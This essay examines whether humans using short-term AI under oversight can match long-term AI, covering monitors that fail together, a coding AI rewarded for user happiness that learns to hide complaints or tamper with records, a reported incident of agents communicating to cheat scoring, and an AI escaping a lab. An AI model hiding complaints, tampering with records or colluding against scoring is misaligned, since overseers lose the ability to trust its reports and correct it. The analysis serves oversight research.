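According to Barak and Edelman, people lose control only if two hypotheses are true. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second, which they doubt, is that in several key fields only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that used only short-term AI would fall far behind. If the second is false, people can have most of the benefits of AI without giving any system long-term goals.

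### Instructions that are hard to write

People with short-term AI still have to tell it what to do. Kosoy gave the example of people defending their computers against a long-term AI. Each step might be a short task, but somebody would have to define "preventing a break-in" precisely enough to give it to a machine as a goal.

Barak answered that hacking is fairly easy to define, since experts already catalogue and score security flaws and anyone can test whether an attack works. He expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, with both sides using AI tools and neither gaining a lasting advantage.

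Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example but still saw two problems with proving software secure. Writing a complete definition of how a large piece of software should behave would take a colossal effort. A proof that the software meets the definition also covers only what is in the definition. If the definition assumes that the hardware works perfectly, an attacker who exploits a hardware fault can still get in. Other fields are even harder, because nobody can prove that a laboratory's precautions will stop every dangerous leak.

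Short-term AI should therefore help defenders most where they can test its work quickly and easily, as in patching a known flaw, and less with tasks like keeping a government's allies loyal.

### Defenders who depend on AI

Christiano had a different worry, that AI used for defense might join the AI it was meant to stop. If AI systems become much better than people at short tasks, people will need AI to catch or contain other AI that misbehaves. But defenders produced by the same methods as the misbehaving AI might have the same fault.

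Adding more defenders helps most when they fail independently. Suppose three AI monitors each miss an attack 10 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same attack once in 1,000 attacks. If a common fault also disables all three 5 percent of the time, they miss about one attack in 20. This is a realistic concern because AI models make correlated errors.

Christiano also argued that long-term goals could appear by accident, even if Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis is false. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it when users seem happy in the first hour. The AI may learn to hide complaints or tamper with the records. If the company discovers this weeks later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid anything people would later discover. An AI that learns the latter cares about what happens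 long after its task ends, although nobody intended that.

In 2022 he guessed that there was a 40 percent chance that such tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. The behaviour he described has since occurred. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 had short tasks and seem to have been mainly trying to cheat the scoring. The incident supports the first half of his argument but doesn't show that retraining produces long-term goals.

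Barak answered that the work could be divided. One AI would write code, another would look for bugs in it, and each would have its own simple measure of success. An engineer AI would have to make claims such as "this change will make the website faster", which people can check without understanding the code. Christiano liked the idea but doubted that it would work indefinitely. He compared it to people with no knowledge of software overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good today. He could accept 75 percent confidence that this would not be a problem, but he thought 99 percent confidence would be hard to defend.

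### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people competing with help from machines. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses a computer. He writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that his idea was to combine the best of human and machine.

In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" chess tournament that anyone could enter with any mixture of people and computers. The prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters with several computers each, Kasparov writes in an essay excerpted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010). The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. In the part that HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes, Kasparov writes that their skill at "coaching" the machines made up for their opponents' better understanding of chess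 and greater computing power.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, won all eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, although chess programs were already stronger than any person.

The human contribution seems to have disappeared as programs improved. Barak and Edelman note that no major advanced chess tournament seems to have taken place since the release of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, presumably because the human players would be superfluous. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that when a program is far better at choosing moves, a person has few chances to improve its choices and many to spoil them. They add that people can still contribute by choosing, configuring and supervising programs.

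Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated this change. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned chess only by playing against itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a "manager" program chose between them. The score is the share of points won against a third program, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
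| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48–0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained to recognise which partner to trust | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" manager | 0.80 |

The trained manager saw only the position, never the suggested moves. Knowing the partners' strengths apparently helped more than knowing chess, which fits Kasparov's story about the amateurs.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. The team still beat Leela alone when the mismatch was modest, but with larger mismatches neither the trained manager nor the chess engine produced any gain. The oracle still produced one, so the weaker partner must have suggested some good moves. But the oracle could simulate the opponent's replies, which no real player can do.

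### Do people improve on the AI that helps them?

As an AI gets stronger, it becomes harder for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose an AI answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is right in 27 of those. The pair would score 97 percent if the person could always tell who was right, but only 70 percent if the person overruled the AI in every disagreement.

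If the AI improves to 99 percent accuracy, the person is right in only about one disagreement in 43. To help, the person has to overrule the AI in that one and defer to it in the rest.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever partner was better alone. The teams scored 0.46 above people alone when people were the better partner, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

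In one experiment, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

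These experiments ended in 2023, and most of them tested older kinds of AI. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, but later evidence does not support reading this as a sign that teams were catching up. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI. The teams' gain over people alone was 0.53, and their shortfall against the better partner was 0.35. AI agents did the searching and reading for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included an AI working alone.

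In a conflict, an aided person's opponent would be the AI working alone. By the earlier formula for a single contest, a shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations gives the aided person about a 40 percent chance of beating an equally good AI. Over 100 independent contests, the aided person would have only about a 2 percent chance of winning more than half. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments involved tasks such as judging reviews rather than fighting an adversary, and their results varied widely.

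Better teamwork might remove the shortfall. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had divided the work in advance, and in most of the others a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

People may also need practice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 of 74 had told participants whether their answers were right. Where the AI explained its advice, teams that received feedback beat the better partner by about 0.30, while teams without it fell short by 0.31. The evidence is tentative because none of the studies had compared the same task with and without feedback.

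If Berger and colleagues are right, people with AI will do best at short-term tasks, where they soon find out whether the AI's advice was good. A chief executive who follows an adviser's ten-year plan gets that feedback too late to learn from it.

### The price of asking for approval

Human approval also lengthens the decision cycle. Suppose both firms' AI systems analyse a problem in 10 minutes, and the human chief executive needs another two hours to read and approve the proposal. If the decision takes effect at once, as it might in a computer network, the human-led firm's cycle is 13 times as long as the other firm's. If carrying it out takes a day, the cycle is only 8 percent longer.

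The number of decisions matters as well. At 240 words a minute, a person reads a 300-word proposal in 75 seconds and could get through 384 in an eight-hour day without stopping to think. A thousand copies of an AI, each making one proposal an hour, would produce 24,000 a day, which would take 63 people to read.

People don't have to approve every action, though. Banks already let software block suspicious card payments instantly, and staff handle complaints afterwards. This keeps the speed, but somebody has to write the rules in advance, which brings back Kosoy's problem, and people have to trust the software to follow them, which brings back Christiano's.

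### Is short-term AI still short-term?

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when AI systems could do only small pieces of work. METR's time horizons, which are based on how long software tasks take human experts, have grown greatly since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

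In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that a stricter version of this measure, which requires an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent, was doubling about every four months. Going from sixteen hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes about seven doublings, so AI systems would reach year-long tasks in a little over two years if the trend continued.

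A software project may take a person a year and still be short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense, because people can test each part as soon as it is ready. A head of state, by contrast, may take five minutes to decide whether to break off an alliance and not learn for ten years whether the decision was wise. METR's tasks are like the software project, so its results do not show that AI can predict events years ahead, or that any AI has goals that last that long.

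The results do weaken one of Barak and Edelman's other arguments. Barak and Edelman expected long tasks to be hard to learn, because an AI rewarded only at the end of a task must finish it before it has any reward to learn from. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, an AI completes 100 steps about 37 percent of the time but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers have evidently found ways to teach AI systems longer tasks, at least in software, where the AI can test its work along the way.

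Longer tasks also give people fewer chances to check an AI's work. Someone who assigns an AI one-hour tasks sees 16 results in the time that someone who assigns 16-hour tasks sees one. People can still check the longer work, but doing so properly takes more time, and a busy company may decide not to.

### How long does a lead last?

If one side has a better AI, the other side's AI will probably catch up. We can estimate how long this takes by comparing closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open models, which anyone can download. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. Its 2024 study found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test.

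The advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, an AI with a three-month lead can do tasks 1.7 times as long, and one with a 22-month lead can do tasks about 45 times as long.

The lag could overstate or understate the danger. People defending themselves could often use closed models too, and then they would not lag behind an AI of the same kind. But companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so an AI that escaped from a laboratory might be ahead of anything available to the public. Developers may also tune open models to do well on the standard tests, which would make them look closer to the best models than they are.

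Three months is a long time in a conflict, even if it is short for an industry. An AI that could break into important networks within days would have many chances to act before its rivals caught up, especially if each success made the next one easier.

### Which advantages can people copy?

Short-range models are the easiest of the four advantages to copy. For a few dollars, people can use the same AI forecasts as their opponent, or similar ones. People who do this lose accuracy mainly when they wrongly overrule a better forecaster. The other advantages depend on how much people delegate to AI.

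| Advantage | What aided people can copy | What they lose by approving every action |
|---|---|---|
| Better short-range models | Nearly all of it, if they have a comparable AI | Accuracy, when they overrule good advice |
| Faster decisions | The analysis | Minutes or hours per decision, which matters most in computer networks |
| Wider attention | Watching and sorting information | Anything important that the AI's summary leaves out |
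| More parallel action | Routine actions under rules written in advance | Nearly all of it, since a person approves one action at a time |

People with AI help can therefore match an AI's knowledge more easily than its speed. The elite debaters also had trouble keeping up, since slowing the AI down helped them much more than practising with it.

People can regain speed and parallel action by letting their AI act without asking, but the more they do this, the more they depend on systems that might share the opponent's faults. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI take actions that people can easily undo, such as blocking a login, and to require approval for the rest. An attacker could respond by forcing decisions that are both urgent and hard to reverse, such as whether to shut down a hospital's network during surgery.
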